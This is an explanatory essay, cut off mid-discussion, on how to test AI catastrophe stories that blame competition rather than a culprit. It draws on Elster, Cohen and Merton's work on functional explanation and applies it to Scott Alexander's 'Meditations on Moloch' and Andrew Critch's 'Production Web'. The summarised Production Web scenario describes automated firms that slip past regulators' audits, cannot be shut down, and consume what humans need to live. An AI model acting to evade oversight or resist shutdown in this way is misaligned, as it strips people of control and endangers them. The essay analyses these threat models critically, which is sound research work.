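# How to test AI risk stories that blame competition instead of an agent

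## AI disasters without a culprit, and explanation by function

Most accounts of how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe have a culprit, such as an AI system that pursues a goal its makers never intended, or a person or government that uses AI to seize power. In an agentless story, the cause is a process like competition rather than a person, firm or AI system. For example, competing firms and states might each hand more of their work and decisions to AI because their rivals do the same, until people no longer control their economies or governments, though nobody wanted that result.

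If such a story is true, one careful company or one well-behaved AI system changes little, because others will carry the process forward. AI researcher Andrew Critch argues this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* for processes that tend to play out whichever agents carry out the steps. In a related scenario, gradual disempowerment, people lose influence bit by bit as institutions stop needing them.

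An AI risk story without a villain is harder to check than one with a villain, because there are no plans or motives to examine. Social scientists faced this difficulty long before AI, for example with the claim that a ritual exists because it holds a community together. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that people who explain things this way often leave out the feedback by which the effect sustains its cause. A story about AI and competition may have the same gap.

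### One power or many

A multipolar scenario is a future in which many actors hold advanced AI and none dominates. The word comes from international relations. According to an EA Forum wiki entry (2021), scholars in that field call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar when it has one, two, or more than two centres of power, though some use "multipolar" for any system with more than one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on AI that far exceeds human ability. He calls the extreme unipolar case a singleton, a world order with a single global decision-making agency. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

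*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) divides possible futures into those where one AI system, a singleton, controls everything and those where many AIs of roughly equal power coexist for a long period. It notes that most discussion, at least until recently, assumed a singleton. Some writers defended that assumption by arguing that AI progress would be explosive, and others took it for granted.

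Multipolar scenarios are easy to confuse with agentless stories, but "multipolar" describes how power is distributed, while "agentless" describes how someone explains a disaster. A multipolar world could end in a catastrophe with an obvious culprit, such as a state that launches a war, and a race among many firms could do its damage before ending with a single winner. Agentless stories do tend to have multipolar settings, because competition requires more than one actor.

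### "Meditations on Moloch"

The most influential story of a disaster without a culprit is "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible whose worshippers sacrificed children. Alexander took him from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where he is the villain of the second part. A 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, traces the name further, to "Moloch's Bargain", a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou on language models that compete for audiences.

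Alexander asks who perpetuates the current system if everyone hates it. He quotes a comic dialogue in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another, though everybody hates it. She replies, "Oh. Well, then stop." Nobody can stop alone, and Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary country whose citizens must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Each citizen obeys because he expects the others to enforce the rules, and they enforce them for the same reason. The rules last even though there is no dictator and nobody gains from them.

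Ginsberg's answer to the question is "Moloch". Alexander says that nobody runs the world, not even a demon. He finds the figure powerful because anyone who pictures the system as an agent soon notices how little it resembles one. The shocks come from people responding to what they expect of one another, not from anyone's will. Readers who treat "Moloch" as the name of something with aims mistake the figure for the explanation.

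He then lists fourteen real or stylised cases and describes their common form. People competing for something get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing some other value. Those who take the chance prosper and those who refuse die out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the sacrificed value is gone.

That form covers cases that work in different ways. In his rat example, the first few rats to reach an island have plenty of food and compose works of art. Their numbers grow until food is short. One sect then drops art to spend more time scrounging, slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. No rat has to foresee this or change its habits, because the population changes as the artists leave fewer descendants. In his arms race example, countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defence because a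 country that does not may be invaded. Governments foresee the danger and choose accordingly, and no country has to disappear. This difference affects whether there is a way out. If a country's neighbours verifiably disarmed, its government could cut spending the next year, whereas any rat sect that revives art goes extinct within a few generations.

Some of Alexander's cases mix choice and selection. A garment maker in a cutthroat industry would like to pay his workers more, but cheaper rivals would take his customers. He may foresee this and keep wages low, or he may raise them, go bankrupt, and leave the industry to owners who never considered a raise. Wages end up low either way, but an investigator would look for shelved plans for a pay rise in the first case and a string of failures among generous employers in the second. Alexander attributes Las Vegas, where he had the vision central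 to his essay, partly to another factor, a quirk in the brain's reward circuits that makes slightly losing bets feel like slightly winning ones. Gamblers therefore keep playing, and casinos stay profitable for the people who build them.

Alexander instead sorts his cases by how intense the competition is. In the first ten, it is intense enough to erode values. In the last four, which include science and the US Congress, it is weaker, and people merely fail to make improvements that nearly all of them would welcome.

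The essay introduces AI through the example of a coffee plantation in Ethiopia. However hard it competes, the plantation cannot let the coffee get too bad, or Americans will stop buying it, and it cannot let conditions get too bad, or Ethiopians will stop working there. Then somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply. The workers' welfare no longer affects profit, so the pressure to maintain it disappears. Alexander extends this step by step to jobs at every skill level. His argument therefore rests on the testable claim that firms treat people tolerably partly because they need them as workers and customers. He hopes that one superintelligent system that shares human values will get far enough ahead to end the competition, and he thinks humanity would be "super-doomed" if several rivals became superintelligent at the same time.

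### Explaining a thing by what it does

To say that rats without art took over because going without art helped them survive is to explain a trait by its effects. Philosophers call this functional explanation, and it is easiest to understand alongside two more familiar kinds. *Teleological Explanations* (Zerella, 2025) gives an everyday example of each.

Rainfall, rock and the slope of the land explain a river's course to the sea. This is a plain causal explanation, and it would be a mistake to add that the water wanted to get there. When a man walks to his refrigerator and takes out food, an adequate explanation has to include his goal, because the goal is part of what moved him. That makes the explanation intentional, but it is still causal, since his wish for food came before the walk. Elster (2015) argues in *Explanation and Mechanisms* that to explain something is always to cite an earlier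 cause, and that intentions can be causes.

The heart is the standard example of explanation by function. Biologists treat the fact that hearts pump blood as a reason why animals have them, but they don't treat the thumping sound hearts make that way. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition in the 1970s that captures this difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) presents it, saying that the function of X is Z means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a consequence of X's being there.

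Taken literally, the first clause looks impossible. A heart forms in the embryo before there is blood for it to pump, so its pumping cannot have caused it. But by natural selection, earlier animals whose hearts pumped blood survived to reproduce, and their descendants inherited hearts. The thumping of those hearts contributed nothing to survival. Zerella reports the objection that my heart pumps my blood and not my ancestors', so the goal of this particular heart still plays no part in its cause. Defenders reply that the explanation concerns hearts in general. That reply is natural for social practices, because the thing to explain is usually a habit or an institution that recurs. Elster (2015), in *Reinforcement and selection*, writes that the effects of a behaviour on one occasion can make it more likely later.

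His example is infants who cry more because their parents pick them up when they cry. We can explain this without supposing that an infant notices the benefit and then cries to get it. An older child who throws a tantrum to get his way has noticed, and parents can usually tell. Attention explains the infant's crying because it followed earlier crying, whereas it explains the tantrum because the child expects it to follow. Much of the argument about competition depends on the same distinction. A firm may drop a safety check because its managers expect to gain by it, or it may have dropped the check for no good reason and then grown.

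Explaining social practices by their effects has a long and disputed history. According to *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*, Émile Durkheim held that the division of labour exists in order to promote social solidarity, and Karl Marx thought that the state served the interests of the ruling class. Critics have found such purposes mysterious because they are mostly not the explicit purposes of any individual. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* places "the heart has the function of pumping blood" beside a sociologist's similarly worded claim that the purpose of a religious ritual is to increase cohesion. The similar wording doesn't show that anything in the history of rituals plays the role that inheritance plays for hearts. Elster thinks that few functional explanations in social science succeed, and he rejects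 the idea that blood feuds exist because they keep populations at a sustainable size. A reviewer of his book *Explaining Social Behavior* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replied that explanations based on feedback from a practice's effects to its survival are common and powerful, and gave markets as an example.

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave this tradition its best-known pair of terms in *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957). He wanted to stop his colleagues from confusing people's motives with the results of their actions. A practice has a manifest function when it helps a specified unit (a person, a group or a whole society) to adapt in a way that people intended. It has a latent function when it helps in a way that nobody intended or recognised. Hopi rain ceremonies do not bring rain, but they may still bring scattered members of the group together and strengthen their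 common identity.

Merton offered this as a better account than "superstition" or "inertia", which he saw explain nothing. But a latent function is first an effect. Even if the ceremonies strengthen the group, that does not show that the Hopi keep holding them for that reason, or that groups without ceremonies fell apart and were replaced by groups that had them. Merton's definition also requires the analyst to say for whom the practice is functional, which is useful for stories about AI. Replacing staff with software may serve the firm and harm the public, and no one can measure how well "the system" adapts.

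### Breakfast and school results

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (not Larry Wright, whose argument about hearts appears above) separated the effect from the feedback in a reply to a student. The exchange is in the University of Wisconsin's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a collection of students' comments on the week's reading with his replies in brackets. One student, Elizabeth Holzer, remembered a cereal advertisement citing a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school, supposedly because of their blood sugar. Social class turned out to explain the result. She offered this as an example of a functional explanation gone wrong.

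Wright answered that "breakfast improves school results" is a claim about what breakfast does, not a functional explanation, whether right or wrong. A functional explanation would be that children eat breakfast because it improves their results. To support that, someone would have to show how doing well at school leads to children eating breakfast.

Two questions need separate evidence. The first is whether the practice has the effect. Richer children may both eat breakfast and get good marks, so a trial that gave breakfast to some children and not to others would help. The second is whether the effect sustains the practice. Parents might notice the better marks and keep cooking, or schools might keep a breakfast programme only where marks rise. But if families eat breakfast because they are hungry in the morning, the better marks do not sustain the practice, however much breakfast helps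 in class. Wright added that Elster is willing to grant that the practice has the effect, but worries about whether the effect sustains the practice.

The same mistake is easy to make with stories about AI and competition. Suppose a study found that firms that let AI systems approve loans without human review made more money. If the firms that automated early weren't already richer or better run, the study would show that unreviewed lending raised profits, but not that those profits make the practice spread. Regulators might forbid it, customers might leave after a scandal, or managers might adopt it because a consultant recommended it and never look at the returns.

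In most agentless stories, the disaster does not reinforce the process that causes it. Automation brings profit or military strength, these bring more automation, and humans lose control as a by-product. The loss of control is like the thumping of a heart, and profit is like the pumping. Someone telling such a story therefore doesn't need to show that anyone gains from humanity's loss of control. They do need to show that the gains from automation are real, that these gains make automation spread, and that the loss of control cannot be separated from them. If firms can keep the profit while keeping people in charge, the feedback may run at full strength without the disaster.

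Competition is a promising place to look for such feedback. Wright notes in the same exchange that even Elster accepts that markets can act on firms somewhat as natural selection acts on animals, because firms with more profitable traits are more likely to survive. But the phrases people use about competition assume this feedback without describing it. Saying that competition "selects for" reckless AI developers implies that developers differ in recklessness, that the reckless ones grow or survive more often, and that they stay reckless. Saying that "competition demands it" implies that some manager or minister expects a loss if he refuses, and that a customer, an investor or a rival army would inflict it. Saying that competition "does not care" who builds a dangerous system implies that the system would have been built even with other companies and other people in the same positions. Each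 phrase makes a factual claim, so we can ask what actual firms, states and AI systems would have to be doing for it to be true.

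## What a functional explanation has to show

In 1979 Elster listed five conditions that a functional explanation has to meet. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, gives the list and then criticises most of it. In Elster's version, a function Y explains why a practice X exists, for some group Z, if and only if:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
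4. The members of Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Elster took the first four conditions from Merton's idea of a latent function and the fifth from the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. He thinks most functional explanations in social science fail the fifth condition because social scientists write as if meeting the first four guaranteed the feedback loop.

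X also has to be a recurring pattern, as Elster writes in an essay for John Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986), because the effects of a single act come too late to explain it. An AI catastrophe that happens once therefore can't be X. In an agentless story, X has to be something firms or governments do repeatedly, such as replacing staff with software.

### A loop that closes and one that does not

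The growth of the American federal bureaucracy meets all five conditions, if the political scientist Morris Fiorina was right about how it happened. Ylikoski uses Russell Hardin's version of the argument, in which X is the growth of government bureaus, Y is the re-election of members of Congress, and Z is the members themselves. Bureaus get their budgets from Congress, so they respond when a member asks them to help with a voter's problem. As bureaus grow, more voters deal with them, and members have more chances to help someone and win a vote. No member has to want a bigger bureaucracy for this reason, or even notice the connection.

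Feedback then runs from re-election to the bureaus. Members who are busy with voters' problems have less time to write laws and supervise officials, so they leave more decisions and resources to the bureaus, which grow further. Members who neglect voters' problems are more likely to lose close elections, so over time Congress fills with members who attend to them. A researcher could check each step, for instance by comparing the election results of members who handle many requests with those who handle few.

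One explanation that fails comes from a letter Marx wrote in 1870. English workers, he wrote, hated Irish workers as competitors who lowered their standard of living, the Irish workers hated them back, and this antagonism kept the English working class powerless. X is the prejudice, Y is a weak labour movement, and Z is the employers. Prejudice of this kind plausibly does weaken a labour movement, employers plausibly do gain, and the workers didn't hate one another in order to enrich their employers. But this account doesn't explain how the employers' gains would keep the prejudice going.

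Marx answered that the press, the pulpit and the comic papers kept prejudice among workers alive on behalf of the ruling classes. If newspaper owners did this to divide the workers, they planned it and are to blame. Otherwise, it is unclear how the gains from the prejudice help explain it. Elster prefers an explanation from the first half of Marx's letter, that people dominated by others find relief in looking down on somebody else. Employers could profit from that feeling without producing it. Elster borrows the sociologist Georg Simmel's distinction between a ruler who divides in order to conquer and a bystander who happens to gain from a quarrel. Similarly, a company that sells military AI to two hostile governments gains from their hostility, but its sales explain the hostility only if they contribute to it.

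### Which of the conditions matter

Ylikoski argues that only the effect and the feedback loop are essential to a functional explanation. If members of Congress read Fiorina and began to expand the bureaus on purpose, the bureaucracy might grow faster. The link between bureaus and votes would still explain the growth, because without it no member could win votes this way. Recognizing the effect makes a difference only when it changes what people try to do.

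He also drops the requirement that somebody benefits, using an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. An air force flies suicide missions, which inspire reckless young people to enlist, and the recruits fly more suicide missions. The practice keeps itself going, though it need not benefit anyone. Scott Alexander's country of compulsory electric shocks is similar, and a standard that required a beneficiary would rule it out from the start.

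The shorter standard suits agentless stories better because firms usually know that automation saves money and adopt it for that reason. Elster would call this an intentional explanation. He would call it functional only if the practice's actual effects sustained it without anyone intending them. The distinction still helps an investigator decide what evidence to look for, as it did with the garment maker's low wages.

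However, people can easily look for intentions in the wrong place. Elster describes academics who apply for military money to do research that they would have done anyway. The US Department of Defense funds some of them and turns others down. The funded research suits the military, yet each scientist can truthfully say that nobody told him what to do. Elster calls this a special type of "filter" explanation, but Ylikoski points out that the Department selects projects by the results it expects, so the outcome has an ordinary intentional explanation, and the intention is the Department's. In the same way, someone who interviewed only the engineers at AI companies might conclude that nobody had chosen the direction of their research, when investors had.

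### When every policy confirms the theory

Elster's main target was the Marxist claim that the state in a capitalist society acts as it does because this serves capital. A cut in business taxes plainly serves capital. A law that shortens the working day costs employers money, but a defender of the theory can reply that rested workers will be more productive in ten years. If that fails, the defender can name a different beneficiary. One student in the University of Wisconsin seminar notes lists three that Elster found in use: the individual capitalist who wants profit, the capitalist class, which may have to restrain greedy individuals, and Capital itself, which may have to distance itself from the class to look legitimate. Almost any law serves one of the three over some period. Elster concluded that this freedom to choose the period and the beneficiary means no evidence could count against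 the theory.

He later put the point more carefully in Roemer's collection, writing that it would be too much to say that anyone can show that anything benefits anything else by choosing the right period, but that the leeway is large and has made Marxist explanation lax. He also notes that the beneficiary changes within Marx's own work. Marx explains systems of property by their benefit to society in general, through faster technical progress, but explains state policies by their benefit to the ruling class.

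Elster also has a logical objection to explanations that rely on distant benefits. If a state lasts because its actions benefit capitalists, then a policy that hurts them now should weaken or change the state now, before the later benefit arrives. Only someone who foresees a gain can accept a loss today in order to get it. So an appeal to benefits in the long run brings in a planner, and without evidence of planning it turns into a conspiracy theory. (There is one way out that doesn't need a planner, which is to show that the practice had enough slack to survive the bad years.)

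Cohen was the most prominent defender of functional explanation in Marxism, and made a similar complaint about his own side. Welfare payments and legal protection for trade unions might serve capitalism indirectly, he writes in Roemer's collection, but somebody has to argue for this carefully. People who make the general claim about the state rarely say what evidence would weaken it. Once they are satisfied that a policy is useful to capitalism, they treat its usefulness as the reason for it, often without noticing that this is a separate claim.

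Stories about AI and competition can also be made to fit any outcome. If a developer releases a system early, it can be said to have been forced to by competition. If it delays release for more testing, it can be said to be protecting its reputation, which is also a competitive asset. If a government requires licences, the explanation can be that large developers gain because small rivals can't afford them. If it requires nothing, the explanation can be that the country gains on its foreign rivals. Any of these explanations may be correct, but if someone would have counted all four events as support for the story, whichever one occurred gives them no evidence that it is true.

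Anyone proposing a functional explanation should specify who benefits, how, and over what period before looking at the evidence. For example, the claim might be that developers who spend less time on testing gain market share within two years, and that this lowers the industry's average testing time. If the cautious developers keep their customers, or average testing time stays level, that claim is wrong. A new claim about national advantage over twenty years might still be true, but it would need its own evidence.

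### Firms that compete, and people who choose

Elster accepted functional explanation in some cases. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), part of his dispute with Cohen, he wrote that "there can be no objection" when social scientists explain market behaviour by a kind of natural selection among competing firms. Such an explanation has the loop that the others lack, because profits help a firm and its traits to survive. Erik Olin Wright adds in the University of Wisconsin notes that this selection still works through the choices of managers, owners, buyers and sellers. The explanation is functional because none of them need have chosen those traits in order to make the firm profitable.

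The concession is narrow. In his 1986 essay, Elster refers readers to a rebuttal, by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, of theories that take the comparison between firms and species very literally. He also explains why we can't simply assume that social selection works. Biologists may assume that some feedback has maintained a useful organ even when they can't give the details, because the theory of natural selection justifies the assumption. Elster sees no such justification for societies, where conditions change so fast that institutions rarely catch up. Without foresight, institutions can adapt only to current conditions. This is a problem for anyone who says that competition will produce a particular type of AI company, because the survivors of one year's market may suit conditions that no longer exist. How strongly competition sorts firms at all has to be settled by evidence.

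Ylikoski thinks Elster asks too little of biologists. Not every animal trait is an adaptation, so biologists also have to be able to specify the mechanism in the case at hand. He holds social scientists to the same standard.

Where nothing resembles natural selection, Elster advises starting with people's choices. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, in the London Review of Books, he describes the most characteristic reasoning in social science as explaining each action by the actor's intentions, and then explaining the overall result as the combined effect of many such actions. He quotes the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson's remark that history is "the result of human action not of human design". Elster thinks the right tool for this is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of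 choices in which each is the best reply to all the others. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody in it and still persist, since nobody gains by changing their choice alone.

Elster applies this to trade unions. Marx pointed out that unions prepare workers for revolution, and Elster suspects that Marx took this for an explanation of what unions do. But that doesn't explain why any particular worker would strike, since he would get the higher wage even if he kept working. Elster tries explanations in a fixed order. He first assumes that workers are selfish and rational, in which case striking may be in their interest because they will deal with the same colleagues for years. If that doesn't fit the facts, he assumes that they care about one another. He assumes that they are irrational only as a last resort, because "irrational" is often just a name for whatever the theory has failed to explain.

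The method doesn't always give an answer, and one case where it fails is automation. Inventors tend to find ways of saving labour when wages rise. One Marxist explanation is that such inventions serve the interest of capital by reducing the demand for workers and so holding wages down. Elster replies that capital can't see or act. An individual firm has a good reason to buy more of the existing machines when wages rise. But once it has done so, as the economist W. E. G. Salter showed in 1960, it has no special reason to look for inventions that save labour rather than something else, since it gains as much from the same cut in costs either way.

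A firm that expected wages to keep rising would have a reason to look specifically for labour-saving inventions. But wages will keep rising only if other firms fail to find ways of doing without workers, and those firms are making the same calculation. Each firm should search for labour-saving inventions only if the others don't, so equally rational firms can't all settle on the same choice. Elster falls back on simpler causes, such as that managers may pay attention to labour because it has just become more expensive. The argument doesn't apply to a firm that buys AI software because it is cheaper than staff, but it casts doubt on the claim that competition steers research towards replacing workers in particular.

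### Does every mechanism come down to individuals?

Elster's demand for mechanisms comes with a doctrine called methodological individualism. He defines it as the view that all social phenomena can in principle be explained "in ways that only involve individuals", meaning their properties, goals, beliefs and actions (quoted in Ylikoski 2017, *Methodological Individualism*). The economist Joseph Schumpeter introduced the term in 1908 for a method of economic theory, and it later became a general thesis about social explanation. The individualists mainly wanted to rule out explanations that rely on historical laws overriding what people do, or on a class or a nation wanting something. Elster accepts words like "firm" and "nation" as shorthand.

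Critics say methodological individualism is either trivial or wrong. If it allows explanations to mention relations between individuals, it also allows them to mention institutions, which consist largely of such relations, and then almost everybody is an individualist. If it forbids mentioning those relations, sociologists lose many good explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* describes a milder form, which requires an explanation of a large social fact to have "micro-foundations", an account of the actions that bring it about.

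An agentless story can meet the milder demand without naming a culprit, because someone has to do each thing in the story but nobody has to want the result. A mechanism may not even have to mention people. *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* argues that mechanisms solve a real problem in testing functional explanations, but that this gives no support to individualism. For example, "banks with many bad loans fail, and other banks take over their branches" describes a mechanism that a researcher can test, though it mentions no person.

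The philosopher Justin Schwartz goes further in defending the social sciences. Elster had objected that functional explanation commits people to believing in strange collective subjects, such as a Capital with its own intentions. In *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* (1993), Schwartz answers that this objection depends on an implausible reading of individualism, one that in effect denies that social phenomena exist.

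### Knowing that before knowing how

Cohen replies to Elster that we can know a practice exists because of its effect before we know how the effect sustains it. In the same way, a child who knows nothing about friction, heat or oxygen can know that a match lit because somebody struck it. Cohen's example in Roemer's collection is an industry in which factories grow larger, and larger factories make each unit more cheaply. If factories grow when growth would lower costs, and not otherwise, a reasonable person will suspect that they grow because growth lowers costs.

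His definition avoids the puzzle of an effect that precedes its cause. He says the factories grew because growth would lower costs in their industry, not because costs fell afterwards. It was already true before any factory grew that growth would lower costs. A functional explanation of this kind rests on what he calls a consequence law, under which a practice appears whenever it would have a certain effect.

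Cohen then describes several ways the explanation might work. Managers might know that larger factories produce more cheaply and build them for that reason. Or they might expand for prestige or by accident, and the firms that grew might drive the others out of business. He also allows for gradual change through use, as when people adapt old ideas to new purposes, and for people who act for the sake of an effect without admitting it to themselves. These processes can operate together or in turn. An industry might drift towards large factories until somebody notices the savings, and then expand on purpose.

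When such details are missing, Cohen proposes looking for parallel cases that agree or disagree with the law, in a passage quoted in the University of Wisconsin notes. If small workshops persist in industries where size brings no savings, and vanish where it does, the explanation gains support. Cohen also uses a thought experiment to show why one case isn't enough. Ten communities without a religion are close to collapse. A prophet visits them, and one community accepts his teaching because its members like his looks. The other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but that need does not explain why it has one.

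Elster came to think that consequence laws were hard to fault in principle, and his objections in the 1986 essay are mostly practical. Cohen wanted to explain why capitalism arose by its benefit to technical progress, but capitalism arose only once, and a single case can't establish a law. Researchers would also do better to look for the mechanism than to collect more cases. Finally, "beneficial" is too vague to test, while optimality is very hard to establish, because someone would have to determine when capitalism became the best system for technical progress.

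Even a perfect correlation could mislead. Elster's example comes from the historian Paul Veyne's work on the ancient world, where poor people resigned themselves to their position and their resignation was useful to their rulers. Severe inequality leads people to make peace with what they can't change, and it also creates the situation in which rulers benefit from their doing so. So even if resignation appeared wherever it would be useful to rulers, its usefulness to them would not explain it.

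The small number of cases is an even greater obstacle for AI stories, because humanity has never lost control of its economy to machines, so the whole story has no parallel cases. Researchers can still study single steps by comparing the thousands of firms that have automated some task with the thousands that have not. Cohen's test can therefore support the claim that automation spreads because it saves money, but it cannot test the claim that automation ends in loss of control.

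Others have defended functional explanation on different grounds. According to the University of Wisconsin notes, Stinchcombe held that many social, psychological and biological processes besides natural selection can carry an effect back to its cause. He saw nothing mysterious in this, since each link is an ordinary cause that a researcher can test. He thought that if people give erratic and unconvincing reasons for an arrangement, and it continues where those reasons don't apply, its unrecognised effects are probably sustaining it. According to Wright, Stinchcombe counts motives among the processes that can carry an effect back to its cause. Stinchcombe's disagreement with Elster is therefore partly about terminology, since Stinchcombe would call an explanation of an election by the voters' interests functional and Elster would call it intentional.

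Harold Kincaid, a philosopher of social science, defends using statistics to test functional explanations. In *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences*, he splits a functional explanation into the same two claims as Wright did, one about a practice's effects and one about why it exists. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, critics complain that functional explanations have little statistical evidence behind them, give no mechanism connecting practices with their persistence, and use natural selection carelessly. Kincaid replies that good statistical evidence can make up for not knowing the mechanism. Doctors had strong grounds to blame smoking for lung cancer before anyone understood how smoke damages cells, and it's hard to see why the standard should be higher for social practices.

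One reason to want a mechanism anyway is that a functional explanation claims both that a practice has an effect and that the practice exists because of that effect. A trial can test whether breakfast improves marks. To test by comparison alone whether children eat breakfast because it improves marks, a researcher would need groups of children for whom it does and groups for whom it doesn't, alike in everything else. A known mechanism, such as schools dropping breakfast programmes when marks fail to rise, is simpler to observe.

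Allen Wood, a philosopher and another contributor to Roemer's collection, agreed with Elster that the functional explanations Elster criticised in Marx were defective. But he denied that this revealed any flaw in functional explanation as a method, and thought Elster's philosophical objections rested on a caricature of it. Schwartz accepts Elster's view that explanation consists in giving mechanisms, but argues that this view serves functional explanation better than Cohen's laws do, because laws about consequences can't adequately explain what a functional explanation is. Philip Pettit's defence instead depends on whether a practice would return after a disturbance.

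### How much mechanism to demand

How much detail a story needs depends on how it will be used. Cohen's standard is enough for raising a hypothesis. If a practice appears where it would be beneficial and is absent where it wouldn't, that is a good reason to investigate, and so is Stinchcombe's sign that people's stated reasons don't fit. The hypothesis should still name the practice, the effect and the beneficiary, because otherwise there is nothing to investigate.

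Estimating a story's probability requires at least a candidate mechanism for each step, and a way to lower the estimate where one is missing. Suppose an analyst thinks it 90% likely that lending decisions without human review raise a bank's profits. Given that, she thinks it 60% likely that the profits make the practice spread, and given both, 50% likely that banks can't keep the profits and also keep people in charge. The whole story is then 27% likely. If she can't think of a way the profits would make the practice spread, she should lower the 60%, but not to zero, since there may be a mechanism she hasn't thought of. Comparisons between banks could justify raising it again.

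High confidence usually requires both kinds of evidence. Shan and Williamson (2021), in *Applying Evidential Pluralism to the social sciences*, argue that establishing a causal claim normally requires establishing both a correlation and a mechanism that could account for it. Veyne's rulers show how a correlation alone can mislead, and Marx's letter shows how easy it is to propose a plausible mechanism without checking it.

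Choosing an intervention requires the most detail about the mechanism, because a measure that works against one mechanism may do nothing against another. Suppose a government wants to save small shoe workshops. If owners expand because they believe large factories are cheaper, evidence that a well-run workshop can match a factory's costs might change their minds. If they expand for prestige, and firms that stay small go bankrupt, the same evidence changes little. A subsidy that made workshops as profitable as factories would help in both cases, because it would change the owners' calculations in the first and keep small firms in business in the second. So officials need to find out which mechanism is at work before they publish advice, but not before they subsidise workshops.

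## Rewriting a story as decisions that someone makes

Applying these standards to an agentless story requires first working out who does each thing in it. Andrew Critch's "Production Web" is a good story to practise on because it is more detailed than most, and because Critch wrote several versions and defended it at length against Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who kept asking which company or AI system would do the harm.

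Critch published the story on 31 March 2021 to illustrate a term he coined, the robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. A RAAP is a process involving many agents that has "a robust tendency to play out irrespective of which agents execute which steps". "Robust" means that the process recovers when something interferes with one of the participants. "Agent-agnostic" means that participants can swap roles without changing where the process leads. A group of people walking to a restaurant has both properties, and Critch supposes that some kind of control loop keeps any such process going. He advises readers not to think of a RAAP as an agent. He doesn't think that all RAAPs are bad, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition among AI regulators because it could become a RAAP that protects people.

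### The Production Web

The story begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing tech companies turn it into management software, which analyses a firm's cash flow, work and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff for them and settle conflicts. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, and those that don't begin to fall behind.

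The most automated companies close deals faster and form a small economy among themselves, covering materials, property, construction and utilities. New manufacturers with robots that can build almost anything join them. Together these companies can operate without outside input, which makes them a "production web". One of them develops engineering software that can also improve the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have given all their human workers very generous retirement packages and replaced them with software and robots.

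People get many cheap goods. Human-run banks are too slow for the automated companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves the regulators who audit them without a paper trail. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because antitrust policy is based on companies' effect on consumers, and consumers are doing well.

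By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against human survival, nobody can shut them down, because people depend on them too much and their sites are too well defended. The companies no longer need to please humans, and less and less of what they do benefits humans. Eventually people run out of things that they need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies.

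Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In the second version, engineering is automated first. The original software writes code, engineers automate their own jobs, and one of the automated companies later invents software that automates management. In the third version, management is again automated first, but some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries require less reporting to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence. When people ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war.

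Critch writes that if one of these stories came true, we could explain it in two ways. The agent-focused explanation is that the combined behaviour of many agents destroyed humanity, with each playing a significant role and none bearing the main responsibility. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually excluded humans from control of the world, and then from existence. He considers the two as compatible as chemical and biological descriptions of a human body, but separates them because they suggest different remedies. The agent-focused explanation suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction, while the agent-agnostic one suggests reducing competitive pressure and helping the participants cooperate.

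### Who does each thing

As a list of decisions, the first version looks roughly like this:

1. Managers let software direct their staff, because it makes more profitable decisions than they do.
2. Boards replace managers and then engineers with software, because they expect to fall behind automated rivals otherwise.
3. Customers and suppliers take their business to the faster companies.
4. The automated companies stop using banks, because waiting for them wastes time.
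5. Judges and regulators leave the companies alone, because they can't see what the companies are doing or show that consumers have suffered.
6. The automated companies keep producing for purposes that serve neither their shareholders nor anybody else, and use up what people need to live.

Critch gives a reason for most of the first five steps, and readers can easily supply the rest. He gives no reason for the sixth and barely says who acts. He writes that resources "gradually become depleted or destroyed", but doesn't say which company takes the last of the drinking water, what it wants the water for, or why its owners would allow it. The closest he comes to a motive is saying that each company's objective is, loosely, to maximise production in its industry. He describes the true objective as a large and opaque network of parameters, which somebody tuned during the early software boom to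 yield productive business practices.

The other two versions don't fill this gap. Putting engineering before management, or automating the banks instead of bypassing them, changes who takes the first, second and fourth steps, but Critch ends all three versions with the same sentence about farmland, water and oxygen. The retellings make it more believable that automation could spread by several routes, but they give no further reason to think any of those routes ends in extinction.

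### "How is this goal concretely implemented?"

In the discussion that followed, Christiano concentrated on the sixth step. He called an AI system "aligned" if it tries to do what the people it works for want. He asked why any company aligned with its shareholders would aim at maximum production: "How is this goal concretely implemented, if none of the agents care about it?" If every machine in a company has the goal of benefiting shareholders, the story must include a point where that goal disappears and a reason the company can no longer pay out what it earns.

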